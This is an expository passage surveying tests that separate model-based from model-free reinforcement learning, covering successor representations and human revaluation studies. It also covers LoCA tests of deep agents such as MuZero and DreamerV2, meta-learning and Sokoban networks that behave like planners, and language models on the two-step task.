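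In the second maze, the agent learned the shortest route to a reward, and then a barrier blocked it. Russek and colleagues kept placing the agent next to the barrier until it learned that it could no longer pass. When returned to the start, the agent with the successor representation still headed for the barrier. The researchers tried a wide range of settings and found none that let an algorithm pass a test it had failed in the main simulations, although poor settings could make a capable algorithm fail.

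Some early experiments found that animals can take a detour correctly, so Russek and colleagues doubt that a stored successor representation, M, explains all flexible behavior. They considered two improvements. An agent can learn the one-step transitions and recalculate M before each choice, which solves the detour, or it can use replay to update M between choices.

Recalculating M leaves one weakness, because T depends on how the agent usually acts. In the six-state example, with the original rewards and transitions, suppose state 4 has a second exit to a state 7 that gives no reward, and the learner has stopped using it. The experimenter then puts the learner directly in state 7, where it finds a reward of 20. A planner now values state 2 at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 and prefers it to state 1. The successor representation predicts no visits to state 7 from state 2, so a learner using it still values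 state 2 at 0.81 and prefers state 1. Only the rewards have changed, but the learner also needs to change what it does in state 4. Russek and colleagues call this policy revaluation, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions.

In their simulation of such a task, the agent that recalculated M kept going to the smaller reward. The agent that updated M by replay found the larger one after replaying 10,000 remembered moves, each time assuming that it would take the best next action instead of its usual one. With too little replay, this agent failed the detour and policy tests but passed the latent-learning test, while an ordinary Dyna agent failed all three.

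Experimenters could use this to tell the methods apart. Shortening the rest before a test, or filling it with a distracting task, should impair a learner that depends on replay. Hurrying the choice should impair a planner more, because a learner that has already replayed only has to look up stored values.

The successor representation may also help explain how the brain combines the two kinds of control. Dopamine neurons seem to signal errors in predicting long-run reward. Standard planning algorithms do not use these errors, yet dopamine also affects people's planning. Russek and colleagues suggest that one dopamine-based learning rule could serve both kinds of control, producing inflexible values when applied to the current state alone and more flexible ones when applied to predicted future states. They acknowledge that this does not explain why changes in dopamine have affected measures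 of model-based control in particular. Others have proposed that the successor representation is in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, but Millidge notes that this remains disputed.

### Reward and transition revaluation in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of change in two experiments with people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task with the same structure as the six-state example. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In the next phase, the sequences start from the second picture, and either the rewards swap places or the third pictures do, each keeping its original reward. Participants then say which of the two first pictures they would rather start from. Researchers had traditionally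 taken success after either change as evidence of model-based learning.

People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts. A purely model-free learner would ignore both changes, and an ideal planner would adjust to both. A weighted average of the two, like the hybrid model of the two-step task, would adjust partly and equally to both. Ordinary replay also predicts no difference, since the same replays are enough for both changes. The result therefore supports the idea that people store some long-run predictions of which states follow which. But these predictions alone would not let someone adjust to changed transitions at all, so any success there requires something else, such as planning or replay.

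A planner could also produce this difference if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, alongside two forms of successor representation. In the six-state example, after the rewards change, one visit to each end state brings the planner's reward estimates to 1.9 for state 5 and 9.1 for state 6, so it switches to state 2. If the transitions change instead, one new experience from each middle state lowers the estimated probability of the old transition only to 0.7. The expected final reward is then 7.3 from state 1 and 3.7 from state 2, so the planner still chooses state 1. After a second experience from each middle state, the estimates are 5.41 and 5.59, and it switches to state 2.

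Longer retraining could separate these explanations. The slow planner would eventually adjust fully to the new transitions, but a successor representation would not unless the person returned to the starting states or replayed the moves from them. Experimenters could also check whether people have learned the new order by asking them which picture now follows which.

The drinking study also included policy revaluation, in a group of 130 low-risk drinkers. One of its simulated learners used a successor representation that assumes random choices, so its predictions still include paths it has stopped taking. In the earlier example, this learner would give each exit from state 4 a probability of one half and value state 2 at 0.405 × 1 + 0.405 × 20, or about 8.5. That is just above the 8.1 for state 1, so it would make the same choice as the planner. Success in policy revaluation therefore does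 not rule out every successor representation.

### More than one dimension

These algorithms differ in what they store (values, long-run predictions or individual transitions) and in when they do most of their computing, so they do not fit on a single line from model-free to model-based. For example, an agent that updates a successor representation by replay stores long-run predictions and revises them at rest, and a single weight such as w cannot describe both facts.

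Collins and Cockburn argue more broadly that model-based and model-free control are each made up of several processes, which researchers should study separately. Both need a way to judge how good an outcome is, which may depend on hunger or tiredness, and a rule for when to try an option that currently looks worse. Before either can start, the learner also has to work out what counts as a state. For example, an animal that treats the absence of food as a new situation can quickly return to its old rate of pressing when the food comes back, without relearning the value of pressing.

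Some learners use a model for purposes other than planning. Someone who knows that two options always give opposite rewards can revise the value of both after trying one, and then choose by stored value. Planners can use stored values too. In the six-state task, a person could look ahead from state 1 to state 3 and see that state 3's stored value has fallen. This person would pass both revaluation tests without thinking about states 5 and 6.

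A person who remembers the last trial and repeats whatever won will look model-free in the two-step task. Collins and Cockburn think the dopamine-based process is probably fairly slow, and that much of people's fast learning comes from working memory or memories of particular events. If so, what researchers measure as model-free control in a short experiment may have little to do with the slow process they mean to measure. This could be one reason the measure has been hard to connect with habits.

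The argument also implies that if stress or a second task lowers w, the drop alone does not show which step of planning was impaired.

Collins and Cockburn still see value in the distinction. They credit it with precise definitions and with much of the progress in understanding dopamine. They also accept it as a high-level account of what information people use to make decisions, which may be enough for applications such as education or AI. Some evidence supports keeping it as an approximation. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, for instance, the coarse measure predicted behavior in a separate devaluation test.

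The approximation is less good at explaining differences between people, which psychiatric studies need to do. Two patients may both have a low w, but if one adjusts to changed rewards but not to changed transitions, and the other adjusts to neither, they probably have different difficulties.

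## Testing deep reinforcement-learning agents with a local change of reward

Researchers can tell whether an artificial agent has a model by reading its program, but they still need behavioral tests because an agent with a model does not necessarily choose as a planner would. This is a particular concern in deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks hold the agent's values, its model, or both.

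Researchers often judge deep reinforcement-learning agents by how much experience they need to learn a single task. Van Seijen and colleagues consider this a poor sign of model use, since an agent may learn quickly only because it explores well or its network has learned to ignore irrelevant details. Testing on a single task also doesn't show the main advantage of a model, which is that the agent can reuse it when the rewards change.

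To test deep reinforcement-learning agents, researchers adapted the tests that neuroscientists use with people and animals. As in outcome devaluation, the agent learns that a reward has shrunk without making the choices that normally lead to it.

### A closed zone around one reward

The test environment has two terminals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching either one ends the episode and gives a reward, and there are no other rewards. The reward at T1 is 4 at first and later drops to 1. The reward at T2 is always 2. An agent can enter the zone around T1 but cannot leave it until the episode ends.

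In the simplest version, the environment is a grid of 25 by 4 squares and γ is 0.97. At that discount, it is worth taking up to 22 extra steps to reach a reward twice as large. When the reward at T1, at one end of the grid, drops from 4 to 1, the best destination from most squares therefore changes from T1 to T2.

The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on the whole grid, with T1 paying 4, until its values or its model stop changing.
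2. T1 now pays 1. The agent starts every episode inside the closed zone, so it experiences the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
3. T1 still pays 1, and the agent trains on the whole grid again.

During the third phase, the experimenters regularly pause training, start the agent about halfway between the terminals, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit. As in the two-room example, an ideal planner succeeds from the first evaluation, while a simple model-free agent can't succeed until it has walked to T1 from outside the zone.

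The Local Change Adaptation regret, or LoCA regret, measures how much extra training the agent needs:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in evaluation i that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose we evaluate an agent every 500 training steps, and it reaches T2 in 0%, 40%, 90% and then 100% of episodes. Its regret is 500 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 850 steps.

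### Results on the grid

The table gives the average regret over ten runs, in thousands of steps. The middle column is for agents that learned the final task without the first two phases. Sarsa(0.95) is SARSA(λ), the model-free rule in the hybrid model of the two-step task, with λ set to 0.95.

| Agent | Learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, 5 times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
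| Model with weak planning | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Model with weak planning, 10 times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The agents with extra states also saw a random label that had no effect on the task, and they had to learn about each square separately for every label. This imitates an agent that has not learned to ignore irrelevant details. With five labels, the full planner learned the task from scratch slightly more slowly than Sarsa, so a researcher who compared only learning speed might have concluded that the planner did not use a model. After the local change, the planner had no regret, while Sarsa had a regret of 14,920 steps.

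The weak planner also has a model, but at each step it recalculates only the value of the square it is on. With ten labels, its LoCA regret was slightly higher than Sarsa's without labels. The comparison is uneven because irrelevant details slow Sarsa down too. With two labels, Sarsa's regret rose to 26,300. But in practice researchers don't know how well an agent's network filters out irrelevant details, so a regret of around 15,000 could come from either a model-based or a model-free agent.

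van Seijen and colleagues nevertheless claimed that the LoCA regret can uniquely identify model-based behavior, even in an agent that represents its surroundings poorly. Their results support this for agents with an accurate model and strong planning, which scored zero. They do not support it for agents with higher scores.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, was the first deep agent to complete the test. Before each move, it uses a learned model to search through possible sequences of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that this model learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices. It does not have to reproduce what the agent will see, and may represent each situation in any way that helps it make these predictions.

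van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a cart with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom, where the cart had to be almost stationary. Close to the top, every action pushed the cart toward T1, which created the closed zone.

With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. It learned the task more slowly than Sarsa when neither had useful earlier training, so learning speed again gave the wrong ranking. But an ideal planner would have scored zero, and the researchers found MuZero's shortfall surprising on such a simple problem.

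The result depended on a setting that makes the search try actions MuZero would not usually take. Regret was 5,930 at a low setting, 2,240 at a slightly higher one, and 4,350 at an even higher one. At the highest settings, MuZero did not learn the correct behavior.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later suggested why this setting might matter. The study trained MuZero agents on three other tasks and tested how accurately their models predicted the rewards of different ways of acting. The predictions got worse as the behavior differed more from that in the training data. MuZero's search normally reduces this problem by favoring familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. After a reward changes, however, the best actions may be ones the agent has largely stopped taking.

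### From a score to pass or fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, including van Seijen, revised the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They pointed out that the regret depends on details such as the time limit and the exact starting area. When the environment is partly random, even a perfect planner sometimes ends up at the wrong terminal.

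Wan and colleagues also questioned what the regret measures. An agent in the third phase can see the whole environment again, and almost any reinforcement-learning agent will eventually adapt. Better exploration or a better representation can speed this up without planning. They therefore conceded that a regret above zero provides little information about model-based learning, which withdraws much of the first paper's claim. A researcher can still distinguish zero regret from regret above zero, but cannot conclude that an agent with a regret of 2,240 is closer to planning than one with a regret of 7,300.

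In the revised test, the agent passes or fails during the second phase, while it is still training only inside the zone. The experimenters regularly pause training, start the agent from locations throughout the environment, and compare its average reward with the best possible. To pass, the agent has to come close to the best possible reward in both phases. If it never does so in the first phase, the test is inconclusive.

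### Agents that have a model and still fail

Wan and colleagues tried the revised test on three agents in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three had a model, seemed to differ only in minor ways, and learned the first task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change in reward.

The agent that passed picks a random square at each step and uses its model to recalculate that square's value. The second agent, like the weak planner in the table, recalculates only the value of the square it is on. It never leaves the zone during the second phase, so its values for squares outside the zone don't change.

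In a short corridor with γ = 0.9, for example, let Z be a square inside the zone, one step from T1, and let A, B and C be squares outside the zone, two, three and four steps from T1. After the first phase, Z is worth 4, A is worth 3.6, B is worth 3.24 and C is worth 2.92. The second phase lowers Z to 1. An agent on A now steps back to B, because that is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 and entering Z is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From B it returns to A, because that is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 and going to C is worth only 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62. It will keep moving between A and B without reaching either terminal.

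Wan and colleagues saw this kind of wandering in both agents that failed. Sarsa has no model, but it earned more than either of them because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. An agent's earnings after a change can therefore mislead us about whether it uses a model.

If the agent also recalculated the outdated values of A and B, they would shrink a little each time, and eventually the route to T2 would have the higher value. The successful agent passed this way, correcting stored values in the background much as Dyna does. It looked only one step ahead when choosing, so an agent can pass the test without a long search when it chooses an action.

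The third agent also updates random squares, but its model predicts where it will be two steps after an action. The second step depends on the agent's usual behavior, which in the first phase was to head for T1. Suppose the agent is on B and considers moving to C, toward T2. The model predicts that the agent will then turn around and be back on B. Since the agent never visits C in the second phase, this prediction does not change, and the agent still cannot find the route to T2. A successor representation that assumes the agent's old behavior has the same weakness.

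van Seijen and colleagues had already found signs of this problem. When they compared models that looked different numbers of steps ahead, the five-step model learned a task from scratch faster than the one-step model, with a regret of 34,510 instead of 42,980. After the local change, its regret was 34,770, while the one-step model's was only 1,680. The feature that helped on a single task made the agent much slower to adapt.

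They thought a similar dependence on old behavior might explain MuZero's result. Wan and colleagues instead attributed it partly to outdated values. MuZero saves the value estimates from its searches and later learns from them, so its estimates outside the zone don't change during the second phase. However, MuZero's reanalyse procedure repeats the search on old experiences with the latest network. This should weaken the effect, so the cause of MuZero's failure remains uncertain.

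### PlaNet, DreamerV2 and outdated experience

Wan and colleagues also tested two deep agents that learn from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions before it acts. DreamerV2 uses its model to simulate sequences and trains a separate network on them, which then chooses its actions. Both agents had to move the tip of a jointed arm to one of two targets and keep it there. The targets corresponded to T1 and T2.

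Both agents adapted poorly, mainly because of the replay buffer, which stores past experience used to train their models. In one version of the experiment, the agents kept all their past experience, so the buffer mixed many old examples in which T1 gave a reward of 4 with new ones in which it gave 1. The models overestimated T1's reward, and the agents did badly even after they could explore the whole environment again.

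In the other version, the experimenters emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behavior. DreamerV2 then learned the correct new reward for T1. But the examples in the second phase came only from the closed zone, so DreamerV2's reward predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier because new training changes the same connections.

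The agents therefore faced a dilemma. Old experience contained false information about T1, but it was also all they had about T2.

Simpler models can avoid the dilemma. Wan and colleagues built a version of Dyna in which learning about one situation changes the predictions for only a few others. It performed nearly optimally on Mountain Car after the reward changed, even when random actions often replaced the ones it chose. A version with neural networks did not, because it either learned from outdated rewards or forgot T2.

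### Forgetting only what is nearby

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues solved the problem in these test environments by changing which memories the agent discards. When an ordinary buffer is full, it drops the oldest memory, wherever it comes from. If their buffer already holds enough memories of situations close to the current one, it drops the oldest of those. Each visit to T1 thus helps remove the memories in which T1 gave a reward of 4, while memories of T2 stay.

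The agent first explores at random to judge which situations are close. A neural network learns to give similar codes to situations one action apart and different codes to the rest. PlaNet and DreamerV2 need whole sequences to learn from, so the researchers kept these agents' old sequences but erased the outdated rewards.

After the reward change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all came close to the best possible performance with this buffer, but not with ordinary ones. The new buffer was also far smaller, holding about 30,000 memories on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one.

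In a small grid environment, Dyna with a very large ordinary buffer also did well for a while in the second phase. During that time, its buffer held enough new data about T1 to outweigh the old data, and it still held data about T2. As more of the T2 data disappeared, performance fell again. An experimenter who tested it only once, during that period, would have concluded that it could adapt.

The new buffer changes what the model learns from but not the planning method, so its success suggests that PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed mainly because their models predicted the wrong rewards, and that their planning was good enough for these tasks. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, though, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect longer routes to require better planning. They also tested only changes in reward. If the transitions changed, the agent might have to relearn which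 situations are close to each other.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) reported that agents adapted faster with a model divided into parts. The agents grouped situations by reward and always ended up with separate parts for T1, T2 and everywhere else. When an agent met an unexpected reward, it cleared the outdated memories for the affected part and retrained only that part. This also worked with noisy rewards and with a closed zone that became slippery in the second phase.

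The division suits this test almost perfectly because the test changes the reward of exactly one such group. It would probably help less if a change affected only some places within a group, or many places with different rewards at once.

### DreamerV3 after other kinds of change

The results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 apply to agents designed between 2018 and 2020, with the memory systems they had then. Researchers have since studied how a newer agent, DreamerV3, responds to changes, but in experiments that differ from the local reward test.

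Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors. An agent that kept its full buffer of about 150,000 memories never recovered. An agent that kept only the latest 10,000 scored much higher than the full-buffer agent in the later part of the test, with 459 versus 256 after the gravity change and 467 versus 173 after the motor change.

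Discarding most of the buffer helped here but not in the test by Wan and colleagues, probably because more of the old experience was still correct in their test. Doubling gravity affects every movement, whereas a new reward at T1 changes nothing else. When Yang increased gravity by only half, the agent with the full buffer returned to a score of about 900, while the one that had discarded its old experience reached only about 716. These results come from a single walking task, with three runs for the main comparisons. The agent also experienced the new conditions wherever it went, so it did not have to use what it learned about a change in one place to make choices elsewhere.

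Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found another way an agent with a good model can behave badly. DreamerV3 learned four small grid tasks one after another and kept all its memories. By the end, it had largely lost its skill at the second task in all three runs, although its model could still distinguish success from failure in that task about as well as when it first learned the task. The old memories did not harm the model here, because learning a new task did not make them false.

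Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the network that chooses actions, using imagined sequences and no new experience. DreamerV3's usual learning method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the network to copy the best quarter of its imagined sequences restored it in all three. The study was small, but it identifies a weakness in the design that DreamerV3 shares with DreamerV2. These agents choose actions with a network separate from the model, so they can fail a behavioral test even when the model contains the information needed to pass.

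## Networks trained without a model that behave like planners

DreamerV3 could fail a test even though its model held the information needed to pass. Conversely, some neural networks make the choices a planner would, although their designers gave them no model and trained them only to earn and predict reward.

"Model-free" can describe either the rule that trains an agent or the way the trained agent chooses actions. For a simple Q-learner, the two are nearly the same, because training fills in a table of values and the agent then looks them up. But a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, can learn to do more than look up values.

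### Learning with fixed weights

In meta-reinforcement learning, a network trains on many related tasks until it can learn new ones quickly. Suppose each task gives the network ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which pays 1 on every pull while the other pays nothing. Which machine pays may change from one task to the next. Staying with a machine that has paid and leaving one that hasn't earns more than always choosing the left machine, which pays in only half the tasks. Over many tasks, a model-free rule gradually adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units, until they encode this better strategy. The units' activity represents which machine pays in the current task.

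Alver and Precup (2021) trained networks on this task in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* The networks guessed on the first pull and chose correctly from then on, averaging 9.5 points out of 10.

To check for this kind of learning, researchers freeze the network's weights and give it new tasks, so anything it still learns must be stored in its activity. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a network with a learning rate of 0.00005 on a task in which the chances of reward sometimes changed. They then froze the weights and estimated a learning rate from the network's choices. This estimated rate was orders of magnitude higher than the training rate, and it rose when the chances of reward changed more often.

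They suggest that the brain may work similarly, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex until its activity alone can support fast learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment that fits this idea, in which the rewarded option switches. Learning across sessions depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on activity there.

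### The two-step task with frozen weights

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a simplified two-step task with one option on each second-stage screen. Each first-stage action led to its usual screen 75% of the time. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better screen was chosen at random for each episode of ten trials, but the transition probabilities never changed. At each step, the network received the current screen, its last action and the last reward.

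The network repeated or switched choices in the same pattern as a pure planner while its weights were frozen. It performed at chance when the experimenters withheld information about rewards.

The 2018 experiment used longer episodes in which the rewards could change. Eight networks each trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and the better and worse screens had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. The networks again behaved like pure planners in 300 further episodes with their weights frozen.

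However, each network had been trained on a million trials, about 5,000 times as many as each participant completed in Daw and colleagues' experiment. That much training gives a network plenty of opportunity to learn a strategy that works only in this task.

### Planning or inferring a hidden state

In 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was not planning and thought it might be a model-free system with a useful way of representing its situation, like some of the learners that Akam and colleagues had simulated. The 2018 results count against the simplest of these learners, which uses only the last trial's result as a cue, because the networks' choices also depended on earlier trials. But the results are compatible with hidden-state inference, in which the learner infers which screen is currently better.

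Wang and Kurth-Nelson also compared one network's prediction errors with those of a planner and a model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's, and the model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none of the rest. But the planner used a single belief about which screen was better, updated after each result, rather than learning a separate value for each screen. The match therefore suggests that the network tracked something like this belief, but does not show that it worked out where each action would lead.

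We need to find out how the network keeps track of rewards and how it uses what it has learned to choose. The table compares three possible strategies in a task like the one from 2018. A usually leads to X and B to Y, and the learner starts each row with no preference. In the last row, the learner receives a signal when the transitions change.

| Before the next choice | Belief with a fixed rule | Belief with planning | Separate values with planning |
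|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A, reaches Y and wins | B | B | B |
| No win on X, then a win on X | No preference | No preference | A |
| Win on Y, then A and B swap their usual screens | B | A | A |

The first row is the usual test, and all three strategies pass it. In the second row, if we ignore the occasional swap in rewards, the first result lowers the probability that X is better from 50% to 10%, and the win brings it back to 50%. A learner that keeps separate values for X and Y, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers the value of X from 0.5 to 0.25, then raises it to 0.625. Y is still worth 0.5, so this learner prefers A.

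Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, fitted several kinds of learner to the choice probabilities of trained networks. Model-based and hidden-state learners fitted best overall, but only the hidden-state learner correctly predicted the probabilities from trial to trial. The networks' activity also resembled hidden-state inference more closely with more training. Ji-An and colleagues later found that a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning also behaved more like a learner that updates beliefs than a standard model-based one.

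Networks are better subjects than animals for such comparisons. Akam and colleagues warned that real experiments produce less data than simulations, and that subjects may mix strategies or use one that no fitted model describes exactly. A network may do the same, but researchers can give it as many trials as they like and read its choice probabilities directly.

These results do not distinguish between the first two strategies in the table. Distinguishing them requires changing the transitions, as in the last row, and the same is true for mice.

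*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a version of the two-step task in which a cue announces when the transitions are reversed. But a network that practices with the cues could learn one rule for the normal transitions and another for the reversed ones. A better test would train the network on many arrangements of actions and screens, then give it a new one. A planner could combine the new transitions with its beliefs about the rewards, whereas a network with only a rule for each familiar arrangement could not.

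Reversing the transitions without warning would be a less informative test of a network trained only on fixed transitions. The network might plan with a model stored in its weights, but it would still fail because those weights are frozen.

Hidden-state inference can also develop when training includes prediction. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a network in which one part learns to predict observations and another uses reinforcement learning to learn values and actions. The network reproduced the choices of animals that appeared to infer which location was currently more rewarding. A network's training method is therefore not enough to determine how it makes choices.

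### Thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. Playing well requires thinking several moves ahead, and a short list of rules is unlikely to be enough.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes DRC, a recurrent agent that learned to play Sokoban from rewards, without being given an explicit model of the game. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every time step.

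The researchers then made the trained agent stand still for a few steps at the start of each level. Nothing in the warehouse changed during these "thinking steps", but the agent could keep processing what it saw. It solved more levels with this extra time. An agent that only looked up a stored response to the picture would have gained nothing from seeing the same picture again.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for another DRC agent. Researchers gave the agent zero to five thinking steps on levels harder than those it had trained on, and it solved more of them with thinking steps than without.

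More detailed results in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) suggest that the agent uses extra thinking time to avoid moves that bring an immediate reward but cause trouble later. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. In some levels, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps, and six steps prevented this mistake.

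This evidence may have another explanation. A recurrent network may need a few steps just to take in the warehouse's layout, especially in a complicated level, so extra time could improve its choices even if it never compared possible futures.

### Looking for plans inside the network

Researchers can examine the activity of the agent's network for signs of a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained linear probes to predict where the agent would later move and which way it would push boxes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes its prediction from a weighted sum of a network's activity.

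The researchers compared these probes with others that received only the raw picture of the level, because some moves are easy to guess from the picture. If a box stands next to an empty target, for example, even a simple classifier may predict that the agent will push it there. Probes that do better when given the network's activity must be using information that the network has already extracted from the picture.

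Probes can also show whether a plan changes while the agent waits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the plans researchers read from the network's activity were inaccurate at first, but quickly became better at predicting the agent's actions as it had more thinking steps. We would expect this if the agent were working out a route before moving. It is harder to explain if the extra steps only help the agent see the level properly, although a clearer view could also make its future moves easier to predict.

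### How general the planning is

A network may plan well in the tasks it trained on but be unable to plan in others. Alver and Precup argue that meta-reinforcement learning produces agents that choose well within a particular family of tasks, using their activity to track which task they are in.

To test this, they trained a second kind of agent on the slot machines. They erased its memory after each pull, but from the second pull on they told it which task it was in. It behaved like the original agent and earned the same average reward. Knowing the task was therefore enough to replace everything the original agent had carried in its activity. They got the same result in a corridor with a goal at either the left or right end. But each experiment had only two possible tasks, so there was little else worth remembering. A network trained on more varied tasks might need to store more.

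Failures on new tasks give this narrow reading more support. Alver and Precup cite an experiment in which an agent trained to make a simulated ant walk forward could not make it walk in the opposite direction. Similar agents did poorly on Meta-World, a benchmark that includes tasks the agents have not practiced. In both cases, the agents had learned to recognize and solve a set of tasks that did not include the new ones.

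Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with pairs of slot machines. They trained some networks on pairs whose chances of paying out always added up to 100%, so a result from one machine also gave information about the other. This training helped with other such pairs but hurt performance when the two chances were independent, because the networks had learned to rely on a relationship that no longer existed.

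These networks could still generalize beyond their exact training examples. Networks trained on pairs of options rewarded 90% and 10% of the time did about as well on harder pairs, rewarded 60% and 40% of the time, as networks trained on the harder pairs. In another task, a network had to find out which of two pictures brought a reward. After training, it could do so from a single choice, even with pictures it had never seen. However, only 14 of the 50 networks in the 2018 version of this task reached the best performance.

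The Sokoban agents also coped with levels harder than those they trained on. But those levels had the same rules and goal, so they do not show whether the agents could plan in a different game. A stronger test would change what a push does or which targets earn a reward, and let the agent find out before it moves. A planner that could use this information should change its route, while a skill specific to the original game would not help the agent adapt.

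More varied training may produce more general planning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of calculating the best action in every state. They expected networks trained on widely varying but related tasks to fall between model-free and model-based control.

Researchers can also add a learned model to such a network. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes an extension of meta-reinforcement learning in which a network uses imagined experience to improve its choices. This resembles Dyna, except that the imagined experience changes the network's activity instead of its weights.

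## Language models on the two-step task

The networks in the previous section practiced versions of the two-step task for up to a million trials before researchers froze their weights. A language model also does the task with fixed weights, but it was trained mainly to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. During the task, it can learn about rewards only in context, from its prompt.

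### Turning the task into text

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a version of the task framed as a story about space travel. In each round, the model chooses a spaceship to planet X or one to planet Y. Each ship reaches its named planet 70% of the time, as in the original task. The model then picks one of two aliens to trade with and receives either treasures or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasures changes slowly over the rounds.

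A computer program writes the prompt, which contains the story, a list of earlier journeys, and a question about which ship to take. Each entry in the list gives the ship, the planet it reached, the alien and the result. The program reads the model's choice from its reply, draws a planet at random, and asks which alien to trade with. It then adds the journey to the list and begins the next round. The list is the model's only record of earlier journeys.

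GPT-3 played 200 runs of 20 rounds. It became less likely to choose the same ship again when a rare transition had led to treasure, and more likely when one had led to junk. Binz and Schulz concluded that it used a deliberate, model-based approach.

The evidence does not rule out a mixture of model-based and model-free control. The 200 runs of 20 rounds gave 3,800 chances to repeat the previous choice of ship. The reported statistics imply that one test used the 1,984 that followed treasure and the other used the 1,816 that followed junk, so each test apparently compared how often the choice was repeated after rare and common transitions. A partly model-based learner would also show both differences, as the mixture did in the earlier table of stay probabilities.

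GPT-3 reasoned less well in other experiments. It gave the quick but wrong answer to questions that require a moment's reflection. In a task about chemicals in wine casks, its predictions stayed the same when the experimenters changed which chemical caused which. Binz and Schulz also warned that standard psychological tasks may be too easy, which would make a model that succeeds at them look more intelligent than it is.

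### Thirty-five models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on the spaceship task and six other psychological experiments. Each model normally played 100 runs of 20 rounds. Its "model-basedness" score was the strength of the interaction between reward and transition, scaled so that a random chooser scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

Models with more parameters tended to score higher (regression coefficient 0.481). Neither the amount of training data nor training on computer code had a clear effect. GPT-4 scored well above the human average, and the other commercial models that could do the task scored about as high as people or higher.

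The relationship with size is less certain than a sample of 35 models suggests, because 24 of them were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. The analysis allowed for this by grouping related models. Some of the model sizes were also the researchers' best estimates, because companies do not always publish them. All 35 models date from 2023 or earlier, so we cannot infer from their scores how today's much more capable models would behave.

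Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked five of the models to reason in writing before choosing. One instruction, to break the problem into smaller steps, raised the average score by 65%. Another was to "take a step back", identify the relevant concepts and principles, and then apply them, which raised the score by 119%. The score therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. A model that writes out its reasoning can also work through the transitions explicitly, which it may not do when it has to answer immediately.

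### How randomness affects the score

Both studies set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a language model's output is, and at zero the model always gives its most probable answer. This makes experiments easier to repeat but complicates the comparison with people, whose choices are partly random.

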